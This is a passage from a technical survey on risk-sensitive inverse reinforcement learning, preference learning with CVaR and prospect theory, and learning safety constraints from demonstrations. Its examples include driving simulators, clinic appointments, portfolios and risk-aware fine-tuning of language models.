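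For all ten participants, the risk-sensitive model predicted the gap between the cars better than a risk-neutral model. Its error was 2.6% to 22.0% smaller, with an average reduction of 10.6%. The improvement was largest for the most cautious participant, who stayed about six car lengths back. In this person's envelope, the chance of the other car slowing down was roughly 50% to 85%, although the true figure was 30%. The improvement was smallest for a participant who stayed about three car lengths back and whose envelope showed no particular bias.

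For the most cautious participant, the risk-sensitive model did worse than the risk-neutral one at a few moments, all when the cars were five or six lengths apart and little was at stake. When the cars were close, the risk-sensitive model assigned a probability of about 89% to the braking that followed, while the risk-neutral model predicted that the driver would move even closer. Average error understates this advantage because a wrong prediction matters most just before a possible collision.

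### Three explanations for one long gap

A model can predict a driver's gap without revealing the reason for it. Suppose that on each trip a short gap carries a 0.1% chance of a collision, while a long gap removes that risk but adds two minutes. For someone who considers a collision as bad as 1,000 lost minutes and takes the odds at face value, the risk costs one minute, so the short gap is better. Three other drivers all prefer the long gap:

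| Driver | A collision is as bad as | Chance the driver believes | Weight in the decision | Cost of the short gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 3,000 lost minutes | 0.1% | 0.1% | 3 minutes |
| Ben | 1,000 lost minutes | 0.1% | 0.3% | 3 minutes |
| Carla | 1,000 lost minutes | 0.3% | 0.3% | 3 minutes |

Anna dislikes collisions more than most people do. Ben knows the odds but judges each choice by its worst third of cases (CVaR with α = 1/3), which triples the weight of a collision. Carla thinks collisions are three times as likely as they are. Watching them for longer may not help tell these explanations apart. If rain doubled both the risk and Carla's estimate of it, the penalty each driver assigns to the short gap would rise to six minutes.

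An automated car that knows the true odds should keep the long gap for Anna but not for Carla, who would want the short one if she knew the odds. Its choice for Ben should depend on whether his extra weight on bad cases is a mistake or a reasonable attitude.

The mathematics of the driving study has the same problem. When the costs are unknown, the calculation uses only the products of the cost weights and the probabilities. Singh and colleagues can sometimes separate the two, because a dislike of being too close affects the driver's choices whatever the other car does, while a high probability of braking gives more weight to every cost that braking brings. But their experiment cannot show whether a high probability comes from belief or from risk attitude, since participants never learned the odds. The most cautious participant may have thought that the other car slowed down more than half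 the time.

This also affects how to read the gain over the risk-neutral model, which assumed that everyone used the true probabilities. A driver who misjudged the probabilities but had no aversion to risk would have counted as risk-sensitive. The study therefore shows that predictions improve when the probabilities can differ from the true ones, but not how much of the improvement comes from risk attitude. Differences in values alone don't seem to explain the improvement, because the risk-neutral model could also adjust its cost weights and still predicted worse. But both models could use only six hand-picked kinds of cost.

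### Choosing situations that tell the explanations apart

A developer learns more by choosing the situations people face than by only watching. Telling the three drivers the true odds would distinguish Carla from the others, if she believed those odds. The developer could then offer Anna and Ben a choice between a certain delay of two minutes and a 0.1% chance of a delay of 1,000 minutes. Anna would take the chance, because it delays her by one minute on average. Ben would take the certain delay, because he counts the chance as three minutes.

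Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Active Learning for Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed letting the car in front choose its manoeuvres to learn about the driver behind. In the simplified braking example, seeing the driver keep a gap of four for a second time adds no information, but a situation where the outcome is worse if the other car does *not* brake would reveal the bottom of the envelope. Their algorithm estimates how much the observation following each manoeuvre would differ from earlier ones, and more often picks manoeuvres likely to produce a larger difference. They tested it on six randomly generated decision problems with simulated decision-makers, none of which involved driving. The algorithm learned the envelope faster and more consistently than the original method, which does not choose what happens next.

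Chen and colleagues also ran a simulator study with people but could not compare the two methods directly, because participants were new to the simulator, often could not drive quite as they intended, and changed their style between sessions to do better. Instead, they had the car in front choose its manoeuvres at random, with fixed probabilities. They then analysed a single continuous session and found that their algorithm would have been likely to choose the manoeuvres that had been informative.

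Active learning finds the envelope faster, but it doesn't separate beliefs from risk attitude, and it may even change the beliefs. If a car brakes more often because braking is informative, the driver behind has good reason to expect more braking. Chen and colleagues assume that the driver's beliefs about the odds stay fixed, though they accept that people adapt. On a real road, the extra braking would also put the driver at risk.

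Stating the odds avoids both problems, but the questions still need care when the developer doesn't know how bad each outcome is for the person. Suppose Dana goes by the worst 15% of cases and finds a moderate loss half as bad as a severe one. Eli goes by the worst 25% and finds it only 30% as bad. With a severe loss set at 100, the CVaR of each option is:

| Choice | Dana | Eli |
|---|---|---|
| A certain moderate loss, or a 10% chance of a severe one | 50 or 66.7, so takes the certain loss | 30 or 40, so takes the certain loss |
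| A 10% chance of a moderate loss, or a 4% chance of a severe one | 33.3 or 26.7, so risks the severe loss | 12 or 16, so risks the moderate loss |

Questions of the first kind can't distinguish Dana from Eli, because both would switch when the chance of a severe loss fell to 7.5%. The second kind works because both losses are rarer than the worst fraction of outcomes that either person considers. The fraction then affects both options equally, so the answer depends only on how the person compares the two losses.

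Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal (2023), in *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning*, automate the search for such questions. They start with a list of candidates, each combining a set of costs with a risk measure. After every answer, they calculate each candidate's regret, which is how much worse the person's choice was, by that candidate's standards, than the best option. A candidate's weight is proportional to

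$$e^{-k \times \text{total regret}}$$

where $k$ sets the speed of learning. If Dana risks the severe loss in the second choice, the candidate that describes Eli has a regret of 16 − 12 = 4, or 0.04 on the researchers' scale from 0 to 1. With their usual $k$ of 4, its weight falls by 15% relative to Dana's. The algorithm then looks for a question on which the two leading candidates disagree strongly, or one that separates the candidates well on average.

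Cheng and colleagues prove that with randomly chosen questions, the weight on the true candidate approaches 100% as the number of questions grows. The proof assumes that the true candidate is on the list, that the person always gives the best answer by their own standards, and that there are at least three possible outcomes. With only two, everyone picks the option with the smaller chance of the worse outcome. The person must also accept the stated probabilities, so the design rules out differences in belief.

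The guarantee doesn't limit how many questions this takes. In simulations with 36 candidates, random questions took up to 5,000 rounds. Designed questions were much faster, but the proof doesn't cover them. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that nobody will answer hundreds of questions for an automated financial adviser. They suggest raising $k$, which produces a confident answer sooner but can select the wrong candidate. When the true attitude was missing from the list, the designed questions eventually led to the closest candidate, while random ones reached no decision.

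No people took part in these simulations, and real people's answers would include mistakes. *A Noise-Robust Elicit-to-Optimize Framework for Distortion Riskmetrics via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses noise for a family of risk measures that includes CVaR.

### Rides, clinic visits and portfolios

Outside the laboratory, researchers usually have to work with the choices people happened to face. Ratliff and Mazumdar (2017), in *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, used real prices and travel times to model a passenger in Washington, D.C., who can take an Uber now or wait for the price to change. At the highest price, about 2.2 times the standard fare, there was a 45% chance of a lower price at the next step. Taking the ride is the safe choice and waiting is a gamble. But a passenger who pays 2.2 times the fare may also be in a hurry, or may not know how often prices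 fall.

Ratliff and Mazumdar simulated their passengers, so the study could not show which explanation fits real ones. They gave each simulated passenger a known attitude to risk, in most cases from prospect theory, and then tried to recover the behaviour from the passenger's choices. When they fitted a prospect-theory model to a prospect-theory passenger, the model's probability of taking the ride differed from the true probability by about one percentage point on average.

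In a separate test, Ratliff and Mazumdar fitted three kinds of value function to 10,000 runs by a simulated agent crossing a grid. The agent was cautious about gains and took risks with losses. All three functions reproduced its most likely path, even though one of them, an exponential, cannot represent that combination. A model can therefore predict familiar behaviour correctly while misrepresenting the agent's risk attitude, and the error may appear only when the choices change.

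*Eliciting patient preferences and predicting behaviour using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Snoswell, Snoswell and Ye, 2024) uses real decisions. The data cover 1,026 series of appointments at an immunology clinic in Brisbane, where patients either attended or missed each appointment. On a scale from −1 to 1, the inferred reward was −0.71 for a video appointment, −0.76 for one in person and 0.95 for being discharged. The researchers conclude that patients slightly prefer video and want to finish treatment soon. These are preferences over outcomes, and the model cannot reveal patients' risk tolerance because it assumes that they maximise expected reward.

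Even the preference for video is uncertain, because the clinic decided the type of each appointment. A patient who had no transport on the day looks the same in the records as one who dislikes visiting the hospital. Private patients showed the strongest preference for video, but there were only eight of them. The fitted model also predicts that patients are about 2% more likely to miss a video appointment, although the study's abstract says the results agree with evidence that offering video can reduce missed appointments.

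Portfolios seem better suited to the purpose, since investors choose how much risk to take. *Inverse Portfolio Optimization with Synthetic Investor Data* (2025) uses how investors divide their money to jointly estimate their risk aversion, their sensitivity to trading costs, and how heavily they penalise investments on environmental, social and governance grounds. Estimating these together makes sense because an investor who rarely buys shares may be avoiding fees rather than risk. The investors were artificial, so the researchers could check the estimates against the true values.

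Beliefs remain a problem with real investors. In a standard textbook model, the share of savings that an investor puts into stocks is

$$\frac{\text{expected extra return}}{\text{risk aversion} \times \text{variance}}$$

where the extra return is the return above that of a safe asset. Suppose the variance is 0.04, which corresponds to a volatility of 20% a year, and an investor holds 25% in stocks. If the investor expects an extra return of 5%, their risk aversion is 5. If they expect only 2%, it is 2. An agent that itself expects 5% would keep the first investor at 25% but move the second to 62.5%. Before making that change, it should ask what return the investor expects.

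### Whether people endorse what they do

Even a correct account of why people act as they do may not describe how they want an agent to act for them. Some behaviour is habit. A driver may keep the following distance an instructor taught years ago without ever having weighed it against the added travel time. *Semantic-Metric Bayesian Risk Fields* (2025) infers risk for robots from the places people avoid and the detours they take in videos. But people also walk around a spot out of politeness, or because they always go that way.

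Some human behaviour compensates for limits that the agent doesn't share. At 30 metres per second, a driver who needs an extra half-second to react must leave a gap 15 metres longer to be equally safe. Singh and colleagues assumed the same reaction timing for all ten participants, so slow reactions could appear as caution in their model. An automated car that copied the longer gap would be allowing for a delay it doesn't have.

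Mistakes cause a similar problem. The maximum-likelihood formula treats them as random, and random mistakes partly cancel out over many actions. But a consistent mistake, such as always misjudging distance in a simulator, looks exactly like a preference. Participants in a simulator also can't be hurt, so their driving may understate their caution, much as people's choices about imaginary money did in Holt and Laury's experiments.

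Clatterbuck and colleagues trust records of behaviour more than answers about hypothetical lotteries, and with good reason, since the records contain decisions with real consequences. But a developer can use both. After inferring that Carla acts as if the chance of a collision were 0.3%, the car could tell her that the true chance is 0.1% and ask whether she still wants to give up two minutes to avoid that risk. If she says yes, she has endorsed the long gap, whatever first led her to keep it.

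## Building risk attitudes into preference learning and training

Standard RLHF has no way to build a person's risk tolerance into the agent, even after a developer has measured it. Schweizer and Geyer-Schulz (2023), in *Evaluating the Risk Alignment of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested the agent of Christiano and colleagues in simple grid worlds and identified two shortcomings. The questions can be constructed so that the answers contain no information about risk, and the algorithm that trains the policy ignores risk regardless. Possible remedies include changing the questions and changing the training.

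### Why comparing trajectories reveals little about risk

Suppose patients compare ten, eight and zero years of good health. They prefer more years to fewer, which ranks the outcomes. To decide whether to give up a certain eight years for a 90% chance of ten, an agent also needs to know how far apart the outcomes are. The Bradley-Terry model estimates these distances from how consistently people answer. If 99% of answers favour ten years over eight and 99% favour eight over zero, both gaps are 4.6 points. With zero years scored at 0, eight years scores 4.6 and ten scores 9.2, so eight years is worth half as much as ten. An agent that maximises the expected score would accept up to a 50% chance of death for two extra years.

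The patients never expressed any such willingness. They agreed in choosing ten years over eight because ten is obviously more. If they had been careless and picked ten years only 60% of the time, that gap would have been 0.4 points, and the agent would have accepted at most an 8% chance of death.

Comparing many different trajectories can determine the distances, but it doesn't reveal a risk attitude. Suppose each day of an illness adds its own penalty, and two patients both find one severe day as bad as four mild ones, so a severe day has four times the penalty of a mild day. The patients may rank every course of the illness identically and still disagree about a gamble. Given a choice between a certain mild day and a 25% chance of a severe day, the first patient is indifferent and the second takes the mild day.

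Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a general test of whether data are sufficient for a purpose. Every reward function that fits the data must lead to the same result. A ranking of trajectories is sufficient when the agent chooses between outcomes that are certain, but not when it chooses between gambles, because people with different risk tolerances can produce the same ranking.

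People sometimes rate a clip lower because the behavior looks reckless, even if it ended well. A reward model can learn from these ratings that driving close to a cyclist is bad. But the size of the penalty depends on how likely the viewers thought a collision was, and nobody asked them for that estimate.

### What a reward function can express

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that a Markovian reward, which depends only on the current state and action, usually cannot encode a patient's utility function, even if the developer already knows that function. If two Markovian rewards rank all trajectories the same way, their returns can differ only by a scale factor and a constant, provided the discount factor is at least 0.5, as it is in nearly all applications. The square root of the return ranks trajectories as the return does but differs from it by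 more than a scale factor and a constant, so no Markovian reward can add up to the square root. The same is true of the other standard risk-averse utility functions.

The right choice for an agent can depend on how much it has already earned, and a reward based only on the current state and action can't take that into account. For example, an agent with a square-root utility over its total points can take 5 points for certain or a 50% chance of 11. If it starts from zero, the sure option has a utility of 2.24 and the gamble has an expected utility of 1.66, so it should take the sure points. If it has already earned 100 points, the sure option has a utility of √105 ≈ 10.25 and the gamble averages 10.27, so it should gamble.

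Skalse and Abate describe an exception in which each state can be reached by only one path. The state then determines the total reward so far, so a developer can build the utility function into the reward. This requires detailed knowledge of the environment, and the resulting reward could produce different behaviour elsewhere. A developer can also find a Markovian reward that makes any chosen policy optimal, provided the policy doesn't depend on history or chance, but a developer who already knows the right policy has little need for a reward.

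### Showing people uncertain outcomes

The questions can compare actions, each with several possible results, instead of finished trajectories. In July 2026, Tung and colleagues tried this with a simulated robot moving among pedestrians. In each scene, the robot can go forward, slow down, stop, or make one of four kinds of turn. Pedestrians don't always react the same way, so the researchers simulated each action 50 times. They described every run with five numbers: the smallest distance to a pedestrian, how far pedestrians had to deviate, progress towards the goal, smoothness of the path, and collisions. Each question asks which of two actions is better, given the spread of results for both.

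The Bradley-Terry formula still turns values into choices, but the value now belongs to an action with uncertain results. Tung and colleagues compared two ways of calculating it:

$$V_{\text{EU}} = \sum_i p_i\,(\theta \cdot \phi_i) \qquad\qquad V_{\text{CPT}} = \sum_i \pi_i\, v(\theta \cdot \phi_i - r)$$

Here $\phi_i$ holds the five numbers for result $i$, and $\theta$ holds the weights the learner must find. The expected-utility learner uses the true probabilities $p_i$. The prospect-theory learner uses decision weights $\pi_i$, a value function $v$ that treats losses differently from gains, and a reference point $r$. It estimates the reward weights and the person's risk parameters together from the same answers.

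If a person overweights rare events, an expected-utility learner will infer the wrong goals. Suppose a collision happens in one of the 50 runs, a 2% chance. The researchers' weighting function, with Tversky and Kahneman's parameter for losses, gives it a decision weight of 7.7%. If we ignore loss aversion, the learner can fit the person's answer only by treating collisions as almost four times as bad as the person finds them. When the chance is 20%, the decision weight is 25% and the learner treats collisions as only a quarter worse than the person finds them, so no single collision penalty fits both answers.

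Tung and colleagues tested the learners on scenes left out of the training data. When the simulated teacher followed expected utility, the expected-utility learner chose better actions, because the prospect-theory learner had to estimate extra parameters for no benefit. When the teacher followed prospect theory, the prospect-theory learner improved steadily with more comparisons, while the expected-utility learner remained clearly worse. This happened both with Tversky and Kahneman's parameters and with a more risk-sensitive set.

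All the teachers were synthetic, and each followed its theory exactly apart from random noise. The experiment shows that the right model of a person helps, but real people may follow neither theory. They also can't take in 100 simulated runs per question. If a developer showed them ten runs of an action with a 2% chance of collision, there would be an 82% chance that none of the runs included a collision. Stating the 2% in words avoids this problem, but then the answer depends on how people react to small percentages.

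After separating the parameters, the developer can keep the reward weights and let the agent use the true probabilities. Alternatively, the agent can maximise prospect-theory value itself. Markowitz and colleagues took this approach with a robot crossing a crowd, first training its neural network for the highest average reward and then retraining only the last layer for prospect-theory value. Bad outcomes became less frequent, but the best ones got slightly worse because the robot gave up some speed. An agent that maximises prospect-theory value may also copy people's errors about probability. In the collision example, it would make detours as though a 2% risk were nearly 8%.

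### Training for the worst cases

A developer can instead leave the questions alone, fit a reward to ordinary comparisons, and train the policy to maximise CVaR, the average return over the worst fraction α of trajectories. This runs into the difficulty that Skalse and Abate identified, because the best action depends on the total so far. The usual solution is to add that information to the state. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, use a version of this method that relies on another way of writing CVaR:

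$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = \max_b \left\{ b - \frac{1}{\alpha}\, E\big[\max(b - X,\, 0)\big] \right\}$$

$X$ is the return and $b$ is a target. The expression inside the square brackets is the shortfall, which is how far the return falls below the target, or zero if it reaches it. The method has four steps:

1. Pick a target $b$.
2. After each action, subtract the reward just earned. The agent sees what is left of the target, its budget, alongside the ordinary state.
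3. Find the policy with the smallest expected shortfall at the end.
4. Repeat for other targets, and keep the target and policy for which the formula gives the highest value.

Gagne and Dayan's example with α = 0.1 shows how the budget works. The agent earns 2 points with probability 0.9. Otherwise, it faces a second decision, where it can take 0 for certain or gamble on a 90% chance of 1 and a 10% chance of −2. With a target of 1, the agent gambles because the average shortfall is 0.3, compared with 1 for playing safe. The formula then gives 1 − (0.1 × 0.3)/0.1 = 0.7. With a target of 0, the agent plays safe and the formula gives 0, so the target of 1 is better. The agent's budget is still 1 when it reaches the second decision, so it carries out its original plan to gamble.

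In this method the agent needs a reward for each step, but people often judge only whole trajectories. Zhao, Aguilar Escamill and colleagues (2024), in *RA-PbRL*, designed an algorithm for that case. It lets the policy depend on everything that has happened so far, and it can maximise either static (whole-trajectory) or nested (step-by-step) CVaR. In each round, it does the following:

1. Work out which models of the environment and which reward functions are still plausible, given the trajectories and answers so far.
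2. Keep every policy that could be the best under some plausible combination.
3. From these, choose the two policies whose CVaR might differ most.
4. Run each policy once, and ask which of the two trajectories is better.

Zhao and colleagues measure performance by regret, the total amount by which the chosen policies fall short of the best possible CVaR. They prove that regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so quadrupling the number of rounds roughly doubles the total and halves the average shortfall per round. For static CVaR, the bound is also proportional to 1/α, so it is 20 times as large at α = 0.05 as for an agent that optimizes the average. For nested CVaR, the bound grows as the rarest state gets rarer. A state that comes up once in 10,000 trajectories contributes a factor of 100, and they show that in some problems no algorithm can avoid this dependence.

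The experiments tested the algorithm on a problem with four states and on a simulated running robot, using 10,000 comparisons for the robot. In bad scenarios, the algorithm's regret was well below that of earlier algorithms. The comparisons came from the simulators' own rewards. The theory also assumes that the algorithm already knows which features of a trajectory matter and how scores turn into choices.

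CVaR training doesn't correct the distances between scores. With α = 0.25, the agent judges each treatment by its worst quarter of cases. If outcomes are measured in years, the gamble between ten years and none has a CVaR of 6, so the agent takes the certain eight. If outcomes are measured by the scores of 0, 4.6 and 9.2 from the nearly unanimous patients, the gamble has a CVaR of 5.5 and the certain eight years has 4.6, so the agent still gambles with the patient's life.

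### Wrong answers and wrong odds

Training for the worst cases also makes errors in the data more costly. Ni and Lai study an agent that asks for one comparison per episode, always against the same reference trajectory, while an adversary reverses some of the answers. When the agent knows how its actions affect the environment, its total regret is at most of the order of

$$\frac{d}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{K}{\alpha}} + \frac{d\,C}{\kappa\,\alpha}$$

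ignoring logarithmic factors and smaller terms. $K$ is the number of episodes, $C$ is the largest number of reversed answers, and $d$ is the number of features in the reward. The symbol κ measures how strongly people's choices respond to a difference in scores. If the response is weak, each answer contains less information and the bound rises.

The first term accounts for learning from honest but noisy answers, and the second accounts for the reversed answers. Lowering α from 1 to 0.05 multiplies the first term by about 4.5 and the second by 20.

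Suppose 10% of a treatment's patients die, and one wrong answer leads the reward model to score death one point too high. The treatment's average score is then wrong by 0.1 points. CVaR with α = 0.1 averages only over the patients who die, so it is wrong by one point, or 1/α = 10 times as much. An equal error in the score for recovery would change the average by 0.9 points but not change this CVaR. The factor of 1/α is therefore a maximum, reached when the error falls entirely on the worst cases. Random noise distorts CVaR less because it is spread across trajectories, and CVaR can't give all of them extra weight at once.

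Errors in probability estimates grow in the same way. If a treatment scores 1 when the patient lives and 0 when the patient dies, and the chance of death $p$ is at most α, then its CVaR is $1 - p/\alpha$. With α = 0.05 and a true risk of 2%, the CVaR is 0.6. A hospital that underestimates the risk as 1% will calculate a CVaR of 0.8, an error of 0.2, while its estimate of the average score will be off by only 0.01. Cautious agents therefore have the greatest need for accurate estimates of rare disasters, which are hard to get from a hospital's own records.

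Ni and Lai limit the damage from an adversary who reverses people's answers. They give less weight to answers about unfamiliar kinds of trajectory, where a single answer could move the reward estimate furthest. If the uncertainty about a comparison is twice a chosen threshold, the answer gets half the usual weight. The algorithm sets this weight before it sees the answer, so reversing the answer can't change its weight.

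In the main simulations, which used α = 0.2 and reversed 20 of 6,000 answers, this roughly halved total regret. When the agent knew the odds, regret averaged between 2,603 and 2,700 under four kinds of attack, compared with 5,367 to 5,505 for a version that allowed for wrong answers but weighted all answers equally. A simpler version that assumed every answer was honest sometimes had lower regret. With 80 reversed answers, however, its range of plausible rewards excluded the true reward in all ten trials, so a developer could not rely on its guarantee.

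Trajectories that end in disaster are usually unfamiliar, so the method will tend to discount the first few answers about them, even honest ones, which is a drawback for high-stakes uses. The developer also has to supply an upper limit on the number of wrong answers.

### Risk-aware training of language models

A language model that gives good answers on average may occasionally produce a harmful one. A 2024 method called risk-averse RLHF trains the model on the worst fraction α of its responses to each prompt, with α fixed in advance. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) questions whether a single α suits every use. It favors a small α for medical advice and a larger one for creative writing, where excessive caution makes responses dull or unhelpful.

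Their method trains one model for many values of α, so a user can set α after training without retraining the model. At each training step, the algorithm draws a value of α at random, generates several responses, and gives extra weight to those that fall below a threshold, which is much like the target $b$ above. A small added network uses α to adjust some of the model's attention parameters. The network adds about 1% to the parameters of the main test model, which has only 70 million.

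The table gives average scores for the worst 20% and the worst 80% of responses. Higher scores are better. The adjustable model never trained on either value of α.

| Model | Safety, worst 20% | Safety, worst 80% | Positive film reviews, worst 20% | Positive film reviews, worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −2.83 | −2.38 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Original, with α stated in the prompt | 0.98 | 1.63 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
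| Training at α = 0.1 only | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Training at α = 0.9 only | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Adjustable α | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

Telling the original model how cautious to be helped far less than training it. On the safety task, though, a model always trained for the worst 10% scored almost as well as the adjustable one at both levels. The adjustable setting seems more useful for film reviews, but those scores varied by about 0.2 between runs. The scores came from automated classifiers, with no human judges. A separate language model, used as a check, rated the adjustable model about the same as models trained for one specific α. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that human evaluation would be valuable.

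Other methods compare responses directly without fitting a score. Suppose one response beats every rival 60% of the time, while another beats half its rivals 90% of the time and the other half 30%. Both win 60% on average, but the second wins only 30% against the harder half of its rivals. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, train language models to account for these harder rivals, using either CVaR or entropic risk, which gives results smoothly more weight the worse they are.

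A response counted as a win only if a language model preferred it and an automated safety model rated it less harmful. On the worst 12.5% of 100 random prompts, the best risk-sensitive model won 37.1% of comparisons, compared with 27.1% for the corresponding risk-neutral model. This difference is encouraging, but it is based on about a dozen prompts, and each figure had a spread of around ten points. The best model used entropic risk. A model trained with CVaR at α = 0.125, the same fraction as in the test, won only 30.8%. On prompts involving the most severe harms, both CVaR models did slightly worse than the risk-neutral one.

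*Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses "risk" in a sense unrelated to a person's caution, to mean the danger that training moves a language model too far from its original behaviour and damages its abilities. The method extends direct preference optimization by applying a nested risk measure to this drift at every token, the unit of text that a model produces in one step. On three text datasets, it achieved a better balance between following preferences and limiting drift. But if the original model gave dangerous medical advice, a model that stays close to it can still do so.

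### Where α comes from

Fitting a prospect-theory model to people's answers uses evidence about their risk attitude, but it may treat their misjudged probabilities as preferences. CVaR training uses the best available probabilities, but the tail level α can't be learned from ordinary comparisons, so someone has to choose it. Leaving that choice to users assumes they know what the worst 20% of responses would look like.

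For a particular patient, a question about a gamble can supply the number. The cautious patient in the earlier dosing example rated survival with kidney damage at 80 out of 100 and would accept at most a 5% chance of death for a full recovery. At that limit, the gamble and the certain outcome should have the same CVaR:

$$100\left(1 - \frac{0.05}{\alpha}\right) = 80, \quad\text{so}\quad \alpha = 0.25$$

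A risk-neutral patient would accept 20%, which gives α = 1. In choices of this form, CVaR implies that a person's limit is α times the risk-neutral limit.

The developer can check this with a second question. Suppose the cautious patient rates a milder condition at 95. Someone who goes by the average would accept a 5% chance of death to cure it, so with α = 0.25 this patient should accept at most 1.25%. If the patient would accept 3%, no single α fits both answers, and an agent trained with α = 0.25 would withhold a treatment the patient wants.

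## Learning safety limits and ethical constraints from feedback

If a developer writes a safety rule into the reward as a penalty, the agent can break the rule whenever it expects to gain more than it loses. The sepsis agent, for example, lost 10 points for violating a guideline. With a penalty of 30 points, one violation would cancel out the whole difference in reward between death and survival. But the agent would still risk a violation for a small enough gain in survival. An action with a 1% chance of causing a violation would lose it 0.3 points on average, so it would take that chance for any gain in survival above one percentage point.

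A constraint can rule out an action. Sun and Tang's sepsis algorithm, for example, excludes treatments that clinicians were unlikely to choose. A developer can set a maximum dose in the same way, because the dose is part of the action. Most harms, such as infections and collisions, follow from an action only some of the time, so the developer has to limit how often they happen.

### A budget for harm

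The usual approach keeps two separate totals, one for reward and one for cost. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, give the standard objective, which in its simplest form is

$$\max_\pi \; E_\pi[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad E_\pi[C] \le d$$

Here $R$ is the total reward under policy $\pi$, $C$ is the total cost, and $d$ is the budget. The agent looks for the policy with the highest average reward among those whose average cost stays within the budget.

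Many training algorithms enforce the budget with a multiplier λ, a penalty per unit of cost that changes during training. The agent maximises $E[R] - \lambda(E[C] - d)$. After each round, the algorithm raises λ if the average cost is over budget and lowers it if the cost is under budget, but never below zero.

Suppose a hospital allows three infections per 100 patients, and the agent can choose between three policies. After each round, λ rises by a quarter of the excess. The last three columns show the reward minus λ times the infections:

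| Policy | Reward | Infections per 100 patients | λ = 0 | λ = 0.75 | λ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 6 | **90** | **85.5** | 81 |
| B | 86 | 3 | 86 | 83.75 | **81.5** |
| C | 80 | 1 | 80 | 79.25 | 78.5 |

The agent picks A in the first two rounds and exceeds the budget by three infections each time. At λ = 1.5 it switches to B, which exactly meets the budget, and λ stops changing.

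A fixed penalty of 1.5 per infection would have produced the same choice. But if a new drug raised policy A's reward to 92, an agent with the fixed penalty would return to A and its six infections. With the adjustable multiplier, λ would rise to 2.25 and the agent would return to B. The agent still exceeds the budget while λ is rising, so this part of the training should be done in a simulator.

### What an average allows

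A limit on average cost doesn't rule out disasters. Suppose a mild infection counts as 1 point, a death counts as 1,000, and the limit is an average of 1 point per patient. A policy that gives every patient a mild infection meets the limit, and so does one that kills one patient in 1,000 and harms no one else.

A limit on average risk can also let an agent concentrate the risk on a few patients. One participant in the arthritis survey would accept at most a 0.05% chance of a serious side effect. If everyone had that limit and a hospital applied it to the average risk across patients, an agent could expose 5% of patients to a 1% risk and the rest to none. The average would be 0.05%, but the exposed patients would face 20 times the risk they had agreed to. To prevent this, the developer has to apply the limit to each patient separately.

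A developer can also limit the CVaR of the cost, which is its average over the worst cases, or forbid violations entirely. *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) uses the strictest version, in which the agent must respect the limit at every step with probability 1. This suits a dose cap or a wall that a robot must not touch, but not the risk of death in surgery, because every operation carries some risk and the patient may also die without one.

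Any budget above zero is therefore a risk tolerance that someone has to choose. A hospital that treats 20,000 patients a year with a budget of one fatal overdose per 1,000 patients has accepted up to 20 deaths a year. The training algorithm will keep to that limit but doesn't test whether the limit is right.

### Inferring limits from safe behaviour

Often nobody can write the cost down either. An experienced driver keeps away from many dangerous situations without being able to list them. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning tries to recover the limits from demonstrations by looking for things that would have earned more reward but that the expert never did. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, describe a common procedure:

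1. Find the policy with the highest reward, ignoring any limits.
2. Compare the states this policy visits with the states the expert visits, and mark as unsafe those that only the policy visits.
3. Find the best policy that avoids the marked states, and repeat.

The procedure requires a known reward. If a driver avoids a shortcut because it is ugly, and the reward includes only travel time, the algorithm will classify the shortcut as dangerous.

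A learned constraint also has to cover situations that no expert demonstrated. Papadopoulos and Vouros point out that one existing method can be either too conservative or too permissive. The method estimates the probability that each step is safe and multiplies these probabilities along the trajectory. If each of 20 steps is 95% likely to be safe, the whole trajectory scores only 36%, so the agent may become very conservative. But the method also multiplies the score by $e^{\text{reward}}$. A step with a 50% chance of being safe halves the score, but 0.7 points of extra reward doubles it again, so the learned constraint becomes a penalty that reward can outweigh.

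Papadopoulos and Vouros evaluate individual steps instead. Their algorithm is designed to keep the value of an action in an unfamiliar state below that of the nearest demonstrated action, however much reward the unfamiliar action appears to offer. An agent that has strayed still benefits from returning to familiar states, so one doubtful step does not make every later step count as bad.

Experts who behave safely never show where the limit lies, and asking them to cross it would be dangerous. Zhang and colleagues use hypothetical violations instead. Their algorithm learns from the demonstrations how the system moves, then generates slightly altered trajectories that would have earned more reward. Because the expert did not choose these, the algorithm treats them as evidence of a limit. In simulated robot tasks, it recovered constraints better than existing methods that learn from fixed datasets,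 and it did so without any unsafe data. The algorithm assumes that the expert was already doing nearly as well as the limits allow. If a nurse keeps to a slow routine out of habit, it will wrongly treat every faster routine as forbidden.

### Why a learned limit may not transfer

Even with perfect demonstrations, the algorithm may learn a different limit from the one the expert had in mind. An expert who wants to avoid hitting a tree must also avoid every state from which hitting it is inevitable. Qadri and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, the algorithm recovers this larger set of states, which control engineers call the backward reachable tube. The set depends on how well the expert's vehicle can steer and brake.

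For example, a car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop from a speed of 20 metres per second. A lorry that brakes half as hard needs 50 metres. A safety limit learned from a careful lorry driver's demonstrations would therefore rule out being 40 metres from a stationary obstacle at that speed, and a car that obeyed this limit would be needlessly cautious.

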